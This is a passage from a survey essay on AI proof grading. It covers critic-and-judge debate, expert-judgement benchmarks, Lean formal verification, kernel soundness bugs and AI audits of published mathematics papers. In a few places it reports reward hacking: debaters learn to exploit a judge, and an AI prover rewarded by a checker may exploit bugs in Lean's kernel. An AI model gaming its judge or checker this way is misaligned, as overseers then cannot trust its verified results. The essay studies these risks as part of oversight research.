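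A judge that upholds every objection the critic raises would correctly reject 86% of invalid proofs, slightly more than a judge that checks them. But it would also reject every valid proof the critic objects to. If the critic objects to 40% of valid proofs, for example because the author never named a dominating function for xⁿ, this judge accepts at most 60% of them. A judge that checks the objections and wrongly upholds one in ten would reject only 4% of valid proofs because of the critic.

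In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics more often endorsed wrong answers than invented objections to right ones. But they cite other studies, from 2022 and 2024, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that didn't exist. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. A stronger critic may therefore be no better at criticising an author that has improved along with it.

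Debate may also make a judge less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' accuracy before and after a debate, since a judge who already knew the answer would make any debate look successful. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but there was no sign that debate helped Claude Sonnet 4. Overall, the results for AI judges were mixed, and human judges benefited more.

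Training debaters on the judge's verdicts adds a further risk, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models through debate on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but accuracy levelled off below what models reached when a program checked the answers. The researchers think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. They expect more trouble where no answer is objectively right.

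### Expert work without a proof checker

In mathematics, there is a definite answer to whether a condition holds, but in much expert work people have to rely on each other's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can match that judgement when comparing proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart.

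The best of the models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. They based this estimate on a comparison of scores that different people gave to the two proposals. Agreement was 83% on the pairs that another researcher had scored in full, but there were only 50 such pairs.

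Random guessing would score 50%, and each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 was therefore only just above chance, and no other model was clearly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the weakness seems to be that the models focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though Baig and colleagues told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. When the team removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' stated preferences by up to 25 points. Both effects would matter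 in a debate, because the judge reads one side first and knows what the author set out to do.

The human labels also have limits. Researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Overall agreement was no higher afterwards (49%), but among researchers who reported strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. Some disagreements came from misreadings, which a conversation can fix, but others were about how well a technique would work, which is harder to settle by talking.

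TASTE measures agreement about overall quality, so its results provide little evidence about whether models can find a false assumption in a technical argument. A false assumption is a specific error that a single objection can expose, whereas a researcher may prefer one proposal because it is more original or important, even if every assumption in the other is true. A model could also notice that an experiment has no proper control group but misjudge how much researchers would care.

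The low scores also don't mean that models are bad at research in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computation. Unlike a researcher running experiments, a judge who reads a proposal for six minutes gets no results that would correct a wrong initial assumption.

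TASTE suggests that a model shouldn't make the final decision when a dispute depends on expert preference. Critique may still be useful for the parts of expert work that someone can check. If a study treats a hundred readings from one patient as independent, a critic can point to the line that says where the readings came from, and the judge needs only basic statistics to recognize the error. If a proposal assumes that a safety method will keep working on much more capable systems, the critic can name the assumption, but neither the critic nor the judge can look up whether it is true.

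Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could bring out hidden causal assumptions and confounders in scientific work, but they haven't tested this. Researchers could test it by planting errors, as in the proof experiments. They would change one fact in a sound study design so that a required assumption fails, ask a critic to name the assumption, and compare the judge's accuracy with and without the critique. This wouldn't require experts to agree on how good the study is.

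## Formal verification: what a proof checker enforces and what it misses

In a debate, a condition that neither model remembers never comes up. In Lean, the condition is part of the theorem's formal statement, and nobody can use the conclusion without proving it. Lean therefore catches any unmet hypothesis within a proof, but it can still miss one in the statement of the final theorem or in an axiom, or because of a bug in the checker. The evidence on how often this happens is mostly individual cases, plus counts that mix missing conditions with other faults.

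### Conditions as arguments

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, and a theorem in Lean works like a function. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the hypotheses are the function's parameters and the conclusion is its return type. To use a theorem, an author calls the function and passes in a proof of each hypothesis. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that each proof establishes the corresponding hypothesis.

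Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has a version of the dominated convergence theorem with these five arguments.

| Argument | What the author must supply | Powers xⁿ | Tall spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bound` | A function g | The constant 1 | 1/x |
| `F_measurable` | A proof that each fₙ is measurable | Provable | Provable |
| `bound_integrable` | A proof that g is integrable | Provable | False |
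| `h_bound` | A proof that g dominates each fₙ at almost every x | Provable | Provable |
| `h_lim` | A proof that fₙ(x) tends to f(x) at almost every x | Provable | Provable |

Changing the bound does not fix the tall-spike proof. The constant 1 is integrable, but it makes `h_bound` false. No integrable function dominates the tall spikes, so with any bound at least one required argument cannot be supplied, and the step never compiles. The same is true of the slow spikes, so their limit needs a different proof.

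Lean is just as strict about harmless gaps. An author who writes only "by dominated convergence" about the powers also gets an error, and has to supply even the measurability proof that a textbook would omit, though automation can often fill it in. The error shows only that a proof is missing, not whether the hypothesis is unmet or merely unverified. Showing that it is unmet requires a proof of its negation.

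Authors can postpone a proof by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. A formal proof is complete only if nothing in it depends on a `sorry`.

### Conditions that move into the statement

An author who can't prove a condition can assume it instead, as the AI proof writers in *QED* did in ordinary prose. If the formal theorem assumes that an integrable g dominates the sequence, then `bound_integrable` and `h_bound` hold by assumption, and the checker accepts the proof of the altered theorem.

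The effect of the extra assumption depends on the sequence. If the theorem is about arbitrary continuous functions that tend to 0, the assumption makes it narrower than the one the author announced, though it is still true and may be useful. If the fₙ are the tall spikes, no such g exists, so the hypotheses contradict one another and the theorem covers no cases. Lean can then prove any conclusion from them, including that the integrals, which all equal 1, tend to 0.

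A reader can rule out an empty theorem by finding one example that satisfies all its hypotheses. This test doesn't show whether the theorem is narrower than intended. To find that out, someone has to check statement fidelity by comparing the formal statement with the intended one.

A formal statement can easily contain an extra hypothesis by accident. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, most of them from research mathematics, that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. The collection's version of Problem 124, a question by Paul Erdős, contained an unintended hypothesis. The AI system Aristotle proved the statement without using that hypothesis, so the result holds without it. Lean would also have accepted a proof that relied on the hypothesis.

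A missing hypothesis is easier to notice, because it usually makes the statement false, and Lean can't prove a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post shows a short Lean version that compiles and looks right but omits "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement can't be proved.

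Attempts to formalise another Erdős question, Problem 978, improved the original by showing that it needed several further conditions, such as k > 3 for the exponent k − 2.

*Formal Conjectures* regularly runs automated provers on its collection, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal faulty statements. An easy proof of a famous open problem is a warning sign that the formal statement is too weak, but an easy proof of a new theorem isn't, because nobody knows how hard the theorem should be.

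Contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements, equivalent to about 4% of the present collection. The largest categories are "misrepresentation" (48%) and "semantic" errors (35%), and neither counts missing or extra hypotheses separately. The number of faulty statements still in the collection is unknown. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026) mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including counterexamples, empty theorems and unsound axioms.

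### Division by zero and infinite integrals

Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value to some expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In Lean, 1/0 equals 0, and so does the integral of any function that isn't integrable. These conventions usually do no harm, because theorems that need a nonzero denominator or an integrable function include that condition as a hypothesis. For example, applying the rule that x · (1/x) = 1 requires a proof that x is not 0.

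Lean's conventions can cause trouble when a statement relies on the unstated assumption that an expression is meaningful. For example, the functions fₙ(x) = 1/(nx) on (0,1) tend to 0 at every point, but each has an infinite integral, so "the integrals tend to 0" is false in ordinary mathematics. Lean defines each of these integrals to be 0, so the same sentence is true there, and the author can prove it easily without supplying a dominating function.

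This is the only case here in which Lean accepts a sentence that looks just like the false conclusion of a misapplied theorem. A careful formaliser would also claim that every fₙ is integrable, and Lean would reject that claim. Mathlib also has a separate integral, for nonnegative functions, that can equal infinity.

### Assumed theorems

Lean also lets an author declare a theorem as an axiom, without proof. This is useful when an argument cites a major result that nobody has yet formalised.

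If someone adds Dini's theorem to Lean as an axiom in its correct form, anyone who applies it still has to prove compactness. But if the axiom omits compactness, Lean will accept its application to the powers xⁿ on (0,1). Whoever writes the axiom therefore has to state the theorem exactly, just as a grader has to recall it exactly. Mistakes have worse consequences in Lean, because a false axiom can make every other statement provable.

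The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use it to tell a full proof from a conditional one. Mathlib's theorems need at most three standard axioms. If the list contains any other axiom, someone has to read that axiom as carefully as the final theorem.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

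A formal proof is only as reliable as the kernel that checks it. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. The conjecture says that if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number m by 3m + 1, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. Kumar's proof was invalid and passed the check only because of a bug in the kernel.

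skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a person with a proof of `False` could supply any condition of any theorem, including an integrable bound for the tall spikes.

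The bug made the kernel skip a required check on some data types whose definitions have an unused parameter. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it also affected users of `comparator`, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

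The notes for the previous release (2026), from July 22, describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That one didn't affect `comparator`. In September, the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) reported fixes for three more kernel bugs, all found through AI adversarial testing.

Exploiting the two July bugs took deliberately constructed code, so an author who forgets that Dini's theorem needs compactness is very unlikely to get past the kernel that way. The risk is greater with an AI prover that earns a reward for anything the checker accepts. Checking each proof with several checkers written by different people reduces this risk, because an invalid proof then has to exploit a bug in every one.

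### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Three such papers have since been retracted because of a sign error.

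By Xena's count, around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The post proposes four questions to ask before concluding that such a paper is correct.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, according to more than one checker?

The first question is the most likely to expose an extra or contradictory hypothesis, and some of OpenAI's papers fail it. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. If the argument from that corollary to the conjecture misapplies a theorem, Lean could not have detected the error. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who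 sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Other statements are hard to compare because they depend on many definitions. Formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them, and considered the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but weaker evidence that they don't make it too easy.

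A dispute from August 2026 shows what can go wrong when definitions are hard to trace. OpenAI announced a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that groups satisfying two conditions, ICC and property (T), can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. A counterexample consists of two different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra. Lean accepted 37,000 lines of code that included proofs that the groups satisfy both conditions. The next day, J. L. Nielsen argued that one of the groups satisfies neither.

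The disagreement is entirely about whether two conditions hold. If the Lean definitions are standard and the group in the code is the one OpenAI described, Nielsen must be wrong. Otherwise, Lean proved the conditions for something else, so the formal proof can't settle the disagreement for anyone who doubts the definitions. According to 梦晨, Nielsen traced the definitions through the code but left open whether the lemmas about ICC cover every element of the group.

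The second question can be hard to answer in practice. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code did compile on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

In November, nobody had yet run all four tests systematically on OpenAI's papers, though the author saw no reason to expect failures.

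### One line to read and 17 million to check

The Riemann hypothesis shows how well proof checking can work. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof made with the company's model Claude. No person could have checked all of it for unmet hypotheses. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

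They could do this quickly because people had to judge only the statement, which was already in Mathlib and which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In words, it says that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns it one by convention.)

Each condition in the statement matters. If the statement did not exclude −2, −4 and so on, it would be false, and nobody could have proved it. Adding a condition that the imaginary part of s lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 would have been more dangerous, because the theorem would then cover only a case that mathematicians had settled by computer long before. A reader can easily see that the statement has no such condition.

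The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so that definition has to be right too. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that supplied the formal statement. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a badly wrong definition would probably have hindered such proofs.

The remaining checks were mechanical. The communities put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could interfere with them. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann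 Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The main theorems therefore don't rely on an unproved theorem added as an extra axiom, with or without its proper conditions.

Alpöge's release also proves results about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. The statements of these results were new, so they needed a closer reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to show what each rules out. In two of the statements, replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" for the real part of s would let in zeros whose real part is 0 and make the statement false. The condition is a single symbol, and a hurried reader might well miss it.

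A statement written before anyone has a proof is especially trustworthy, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used the existing statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection with only superficial changes.

### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

Most published theorems don't have a vetted formal statement. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, October 2026) warned that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage if done poorly. In December, Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a very large collection of mathematics and computer science papers that its model Gemini 4 had rewritten as Lean definitions, theorems and proofs.

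Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a December 5 survey that found 27,939 papers in the collection, while miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* gives 25,031. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 papers have an entry under "Refuted Key Results", about 4% by either count. About 75% of the papers have remarks on wording differences or other smaller reservations.

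An entry under "Refuted Key Results" typically means that Gemini found a counterexample to its own formal version of a claim and that Lean confirmed the counterexample. Gemini caught an unmet hypothesis this way in a published paper on Bayesian learning. Some of the paper's derivations assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum, and Gemini gave a loss that keeps falling towards 0 without reaching it, as e⁻ˣ does. Gemini then added the missing condition to the several theorems that depended on it and proved the corrected versions. DeepMind's notes describe the gap as repairable.

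The other cases described in news reports are less clearly about unmet hypotheses. A 2025 paper on ergodic theory claimed that certain averages approach 1, but Gemini produced an example in which their real part stays at 1/2. A 2026 conference paper claimed that adding a rule to a set of proof rules made it more powerful, but according to Gemini, the added rule already follows from the others. No published breakdown shows how many of the 1,109 entries concern an unmet hypothesis.

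The 4% figure is not an error rate either, because the formal statement may differ from the paper's claim. Suppose a paper says on its first page that all its spaces are compact, and Gemini omits this hypothesis when it formalises a lemma on page 20. Gemini can then "refute" the lemma with the powers xⁿ on (0,1). This is a correct counterexample to the formal statement, but the paper's lemma is still true. Formalisation can also miss real errors, since a formal statement with an extra hypothesis may be provable even when the paper's claim is false.

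According to the project's website, humans still need to verify the faithfulness of the statements, the remarks and the "megatheorems", which are known results that Gemini entered as axioms because the library had no formal proof of them. Any proof that uses a megatheorem depends on whether Gemini included all of that theorem's conditions. 新智元 describes metadata that labels papers as reviewed by an AI agent and records that nobody had contacted their authors.

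One author, Zeilberger (2026), has since responded, confirming on December 8 that the project had found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy fix. The referees had missed the error, probably because they believed the lemma, which is true, and read the passage a little too quickly. Zeilberger doesn't say whether the fault was a missing condition, but the slow spikes would mislead a referee in the same way. A count of refuted results doesn't include such errors, because a true lemma has no counterexample.

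Formalisation can also hide errors of this kind, because a formal proof shows that a theorem is true without showing that the original argument for it was valid. If a paper misapplies dominated convergence to the slow spikes, an AI formaliser can compute the area instead, and Lean will accept the theorem. Readers learn that the paper's argument was wrong only if the formaliser mentions it.

### Does only the statement need a judge?

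*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that benchmarks of AI proof graders measure the wrong thing. People use AI judges because they can't check long arguments line by line, but Lean can check an argument once it is formal. Miranda considers writing the proof the tractable part once the formal statement is correct. A judge then only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the intended one, which no program can settle. Miranda singles out the benchmark by Gonzalez and colleagues, who decided against formalization because of its cost.

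The argument has become stronger since June, because Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis now exist, each more than ten million lines long, and DeepMind has formalised tens of thousands of papers. Miranda's further claim that the kernel, unlike a panel of judges, can't be confidently wrong was too strong, as Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed a month later. Independent checkers are still far more reliable than any AI grader of ordinary proofs in the published benchmarks.

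The main objection is that most technical arguments aren't formalised. Even among OpenAI's papers, more than half came without Lean code. In applied fields, formalisation has barely begun. Garg (2026) presents EconCSLib, a Lean library for research on economics and computation, with 20 fully formalised papers and 4 partly formalised ones. Until someone formalises an argument, only a person or an AI grader can check it.

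Judging statements isn't easy either, and an AI judge may miss the same errors as the formaliser. GPT-5 did well at spotting incomplete lemma statements in the test by Peyronnet and colleagues, but those were in ordinary prose. Garg has both people and AI judges check the translation of each statement. 新智元 also describes HumanLean, a system from ETH Zurich that traces the theorems and hypotheses a proof cites and looks for differences between the Lean code and the text. No published study seems to report how often extra or missing hypotheses in formal statements are caught.

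A certificate also gives people little understanding of why a condition matters. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts results that Lean has verified but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. Friedman recalls describing a problem to a well-known mathematician, who worked out in one conversation the same list of necessary hypotheses that had taken Friedman and an advisor months. People need this kind of understanding to notice that a formal statement has one condition too many.

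Much expert work outside mathematics depends on conditions that are facts about the world. A Lean formalisation of the theory behind a statistical test would list "the observations are independent" among the theorem's hypotheses. Anyone who applied the theorem to a hundred readings from one patient would have to assume independence, because Lean cannot check where the readings came from. The assumption would at least be explicit, so a reader who knows how the study collected its data could see that it is false.

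## Audits of particular proofs and published papers

Most papers have no formal version, so people also run AI models on the ordinary text. In an audit, someone asks a model to look for errors in existing proofs or papers, then checks the errors it reports. Audits test graders on mistakes that authors really make. But nobody has a complete list of those mistakes, so an audit can show how many of a grader's objections are right but not how many errors it missed. Only one audit, of eight proofs, focuses on unsupported premises, including unmet hypotheses. The others cover errors of every kind, though several describe cases in which a condition was missing or false.

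### Eight attempts at research questions

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested their phrase-searching detector on the eight proofs, and it caught four. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all eight to answer three questions from First Proof, and every answer was wrong or incomplete. One reader had decided before the test which premises were unsupported.

The detector's second stage is a smaller Gemini model, which reads each suspicious sentence with 300 characters of surrounding text. It confirmed five sentences as unsupported premises, and the reader agreed with all five. The catch rate was 50%, but with so few proofs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%.

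The table shows what went wrong in the four proofs that the detector missed.

| Field | What the proof used | Why it fails there |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum field theory (one proof) | A formula for expanding powers of a shifted field, as in ordinary algebra | In three dimensions, shifting the field also changes the correction terms |
| Representation theory (one proof) | The integral formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika | The question's integrand contains a twist that the formula doesn't cover |
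| Algebraic topology (two proofs) | Classical results about slice filtrations | The question's setting has only some of the operations that the classical one provides |

In the representation theory case, the proof treated the twist as if it made no difference and concluded that the answer to the question is no, when it is yes. A small change inside an integral can change its value completely. Over one period, for instance, sin x · sin x integrates to π, but sin x · sin(x + π/2) integrates to 0.

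The detector had little chance of catching this because the sentence contained none of the phrases in the search. Even if it had, the second stage has instructions to pass cited claims, and the proof cited the formula's real authors. A 300-character window would also rarely be enough to compare a formula with the question. The 50% therefore reflects the phrase search and is little evidence of how a grader that reads the whole proof would perform.

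Banerjee and Bhattacharjee expect that a second pass comparing the conditions of every named theorem with the setting would have caught three of the four misses, but they didn't build one. The fourth miss, the expansion formula, has no named theorem to look up.

A check of the 22 citations in the proofs found no confirmed fabrications. Checking that a source exists is therefore a poor test for unmet hypotheses, because a real theorem can be cited where it does not apply.

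The review prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids most of the detector's limits. The grader gets a conjecture, the full paper it comes from and a proposed proof. Each time the proof uses an outside theorem, the grader must check "whether all of its hypotheses hold", and it may search the web for the theorem's exact statement. It may fill in routine details but must say where, so a person can see when the grader has supplied a missing justification itself.

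### A ratio that does not exist

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers. One GPT-5 call lists objective mistakes in a paper, and a second removes those it considers false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, about half of them in the mathematics. The researchers then read 60 papers in which it had reported something potentially serious and confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes (83%). Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor.

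One of Bianchi and colleagues' examples is a clear case of an unmet hypothesis, though they don't count such cases separately. A 2020 conference paper on optimal control compares a fixed plan of actions with data from actions chosen uniformly at random. Its proof carries a bound over from the random actions to the plan by multiplying by the ratio of the two probability distributions, the Radon–Nikodym derivative. This ratio exists only if every set of actions that has probability zero under random choice also has probability zero under the plan.

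Suppose the actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the plan always picks 0.3. The set containing only 0.3 has probability 1 under the plan but 0 under uniform choice. Multiplying 0 by a ratio cannot give 1, so the derivative does not exist. GPT-5 found the problem, and a human reviewer concluded that it invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The proof also stated an upper limit for the ratio, so the checker had a false sentence to object to.

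A second paper claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. (A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if xᵀMx is never negative.) The claim is true if the matrices commute (AB = BA), but it fails for A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], since xᵀABx = −1 when x = (1, −2). The checker caught this error too but labelled it minor, while the human reviewer thought it could affect the paper's results.

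Disagreements about severity matter if people read only the objections that a grader marks as serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the reviewers rated 86 as substantive and the checker rated 76 as substantive, but only 62 were on both lists. A reader who looked only at the checker's list would have missed 24 of the reviewers' 86.

### Theorems that circulate without a condition

Barkallah and colleagues tell their grader to look up a theorem's exact wording before checking its conditions. That doesn't help if the wording itself leaves a condition out.

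In *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, Yang examines a theorem often cited in neuroscience. It says that actor-critic algorithms, which researchers use to model how animals learn from rewards, converge. In these algorithms, one part predicts rewards and another adjusts behaviour. Yang used Kairos, a system of AI agents that tests scientific claims with formal proofs, random trials and simulations, to show that the theorem is false as commonly repeated. That version omits a boundedness assumption, without which the learning process can diverge. Lean checked the counterexamples and a corrected version of the theorem, parts of which rest on axioms that a companion library proves.

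A much simpler rule shows why boundedness matters. Let

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ³/t,

which pushes x towards 0 in steps whose size factor 1/t shrinks over time. From x₁ = 0.5, the values slowly approach 0. From x₁ = 10, the next two are −990 and about 485 million, since each step overshoots 0 by far more than the last. Convergence theorems for rules of this kind typically assume that the values stay bounded. A person who drops that assumption can check the step sizes and the direction of every step, find nothing wrong, and still be mistaken about where the process ends up.

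The refutation concerns the theorem as retold. A model of a particular animal's learning may well satisfy the missing assumption. If it does, the papers that cite the theorem rely on a hypothesis that is met but unverified.

Conditions can be missing from the original papers too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives Lean statements, without proofs, for the main results of 50 papers published in the journal since 2020. People reviewed each statement, then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared it with the paper. In seven papers (14%), the models found that the printed theorem was false because an assumption was missing. The human reviewers had missed all seven, although they had caught a missing measurability condition in another paper.

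Most of these slips are trivial, and specialists would supply the missing conditions without thinking. For example, one theorem needs a set to be nonempty, and another needs a parameter T to be greater than 1 because the inequality may fail at T = 1.

Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials is about polynomials of degree n that start with xⁿ and whose other coefficients are whole numbers between −H and H. According to the theorem, at most a constant times Hⁿ⁻¹ of them have a Galois group, a measure of the symmetry among the roots, smaller than the largest possible one. Browning and colleagues point out that this is false for n = 2, where the exceptions are the quadratics that factor over the whole numbers. There are roughly H log H of these, which exceeds any constant times H once H is large enough, so the theorem needs n to be at least 3.

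Someone who applied the printed version to quadratics would be relying on an unmet hypothesis. A grader that checked every condition in the printed theorem would accept the step. To catch the error, the grader would have to test the theorem as well as the proof that cites it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that formalisation exposed a similar problem in a proof from quantum complexity theory, where a misprint gave a condition as k ≥ md although a later step needs k ≥ 400md.

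### Searching for counterexamples

A theorem that lacks a necessary condition has a counterexample, so a model can test the statement without reading the proof. MathArena, a project that evaluates language models on mathematics, ran this test on a large scale in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of arXiv papers and searched for explicit counterexamples, which the team then verified and rated by severity. Team member Tim Gehrunger reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The numbers of papers below are calculated from the percentages.

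| Finding | What it means | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | A central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Minor error | A simple repair is enough | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Edge case | The intention is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| No counterexample | | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |

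Gehrunger doesn't count missing hypotheses separately, and they could appear in any of the first three rows. If a theorem omits the assumption that a set is nonempty, that would probably count as an edge case. A theorem that holds only under a condition its intended applications don't satisfy would be a major error.

The share of papers with a major error fell sharply, but the later figure comes from only two papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.2%. The rise in papers without any counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much too large to be due to chance. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would mean the papers improved. Another possible reason is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated and errors in such arguments may be harder for a model to detect, which would mean the checker became less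 effective.

A counterexample search is badly suited to existence theorems, because no single example can refute them. It also misses invalid steps in proofs of true theorems, as does DeepMind's count of refuted results.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers. It reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes the kernels of certain maps, but that the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description. A co-author had spotted the same problem a few months earlier, so the check was also an accidental test on a known error. A search for counterexamples to Theorem 17 would presumably have found none.

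Some of the other mistakes were stated theorems that had counterexamples. Castillo-Ramirez values AI checks mainly because counterexamples are so easy to confirm. If a model produces an argument that a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can verify it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. An overseer can often check a counterexample that they couldn't have found themselves.

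### When the objection is wrong

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model. One concerns games in which a referee asks a question of each of two players, who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. It addresses how quickly their chance of winning every round falls when they play n rounds at once. An early human audit wrongly reported that a lemma in the proof had a reversed condition, which would have undermined the argument.

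The lemma is easiest to read in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026), a later paper that uses it without proving it again. Suppose the players win all n rounds with probability θ, and let δ be a tolerance between 0 and 1 for which log(1/θ)/δ is less than n. Then there is a set D of at most log(1/θ)/δ rounds such that, given that the players win every round in D, their chance of winning a round outside D, averaged over those rounds, is at least 1 − δ.

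A greedy procedure produces D. As long as the average chance of losing a remaining round is greater than δ, the procedure adds a round that the players lose with probability greater than δ. Each addition multiplies the probability of winning all of D by less than 1 − δ. That probability can never fall below θ, so the procedure must eventually stop.

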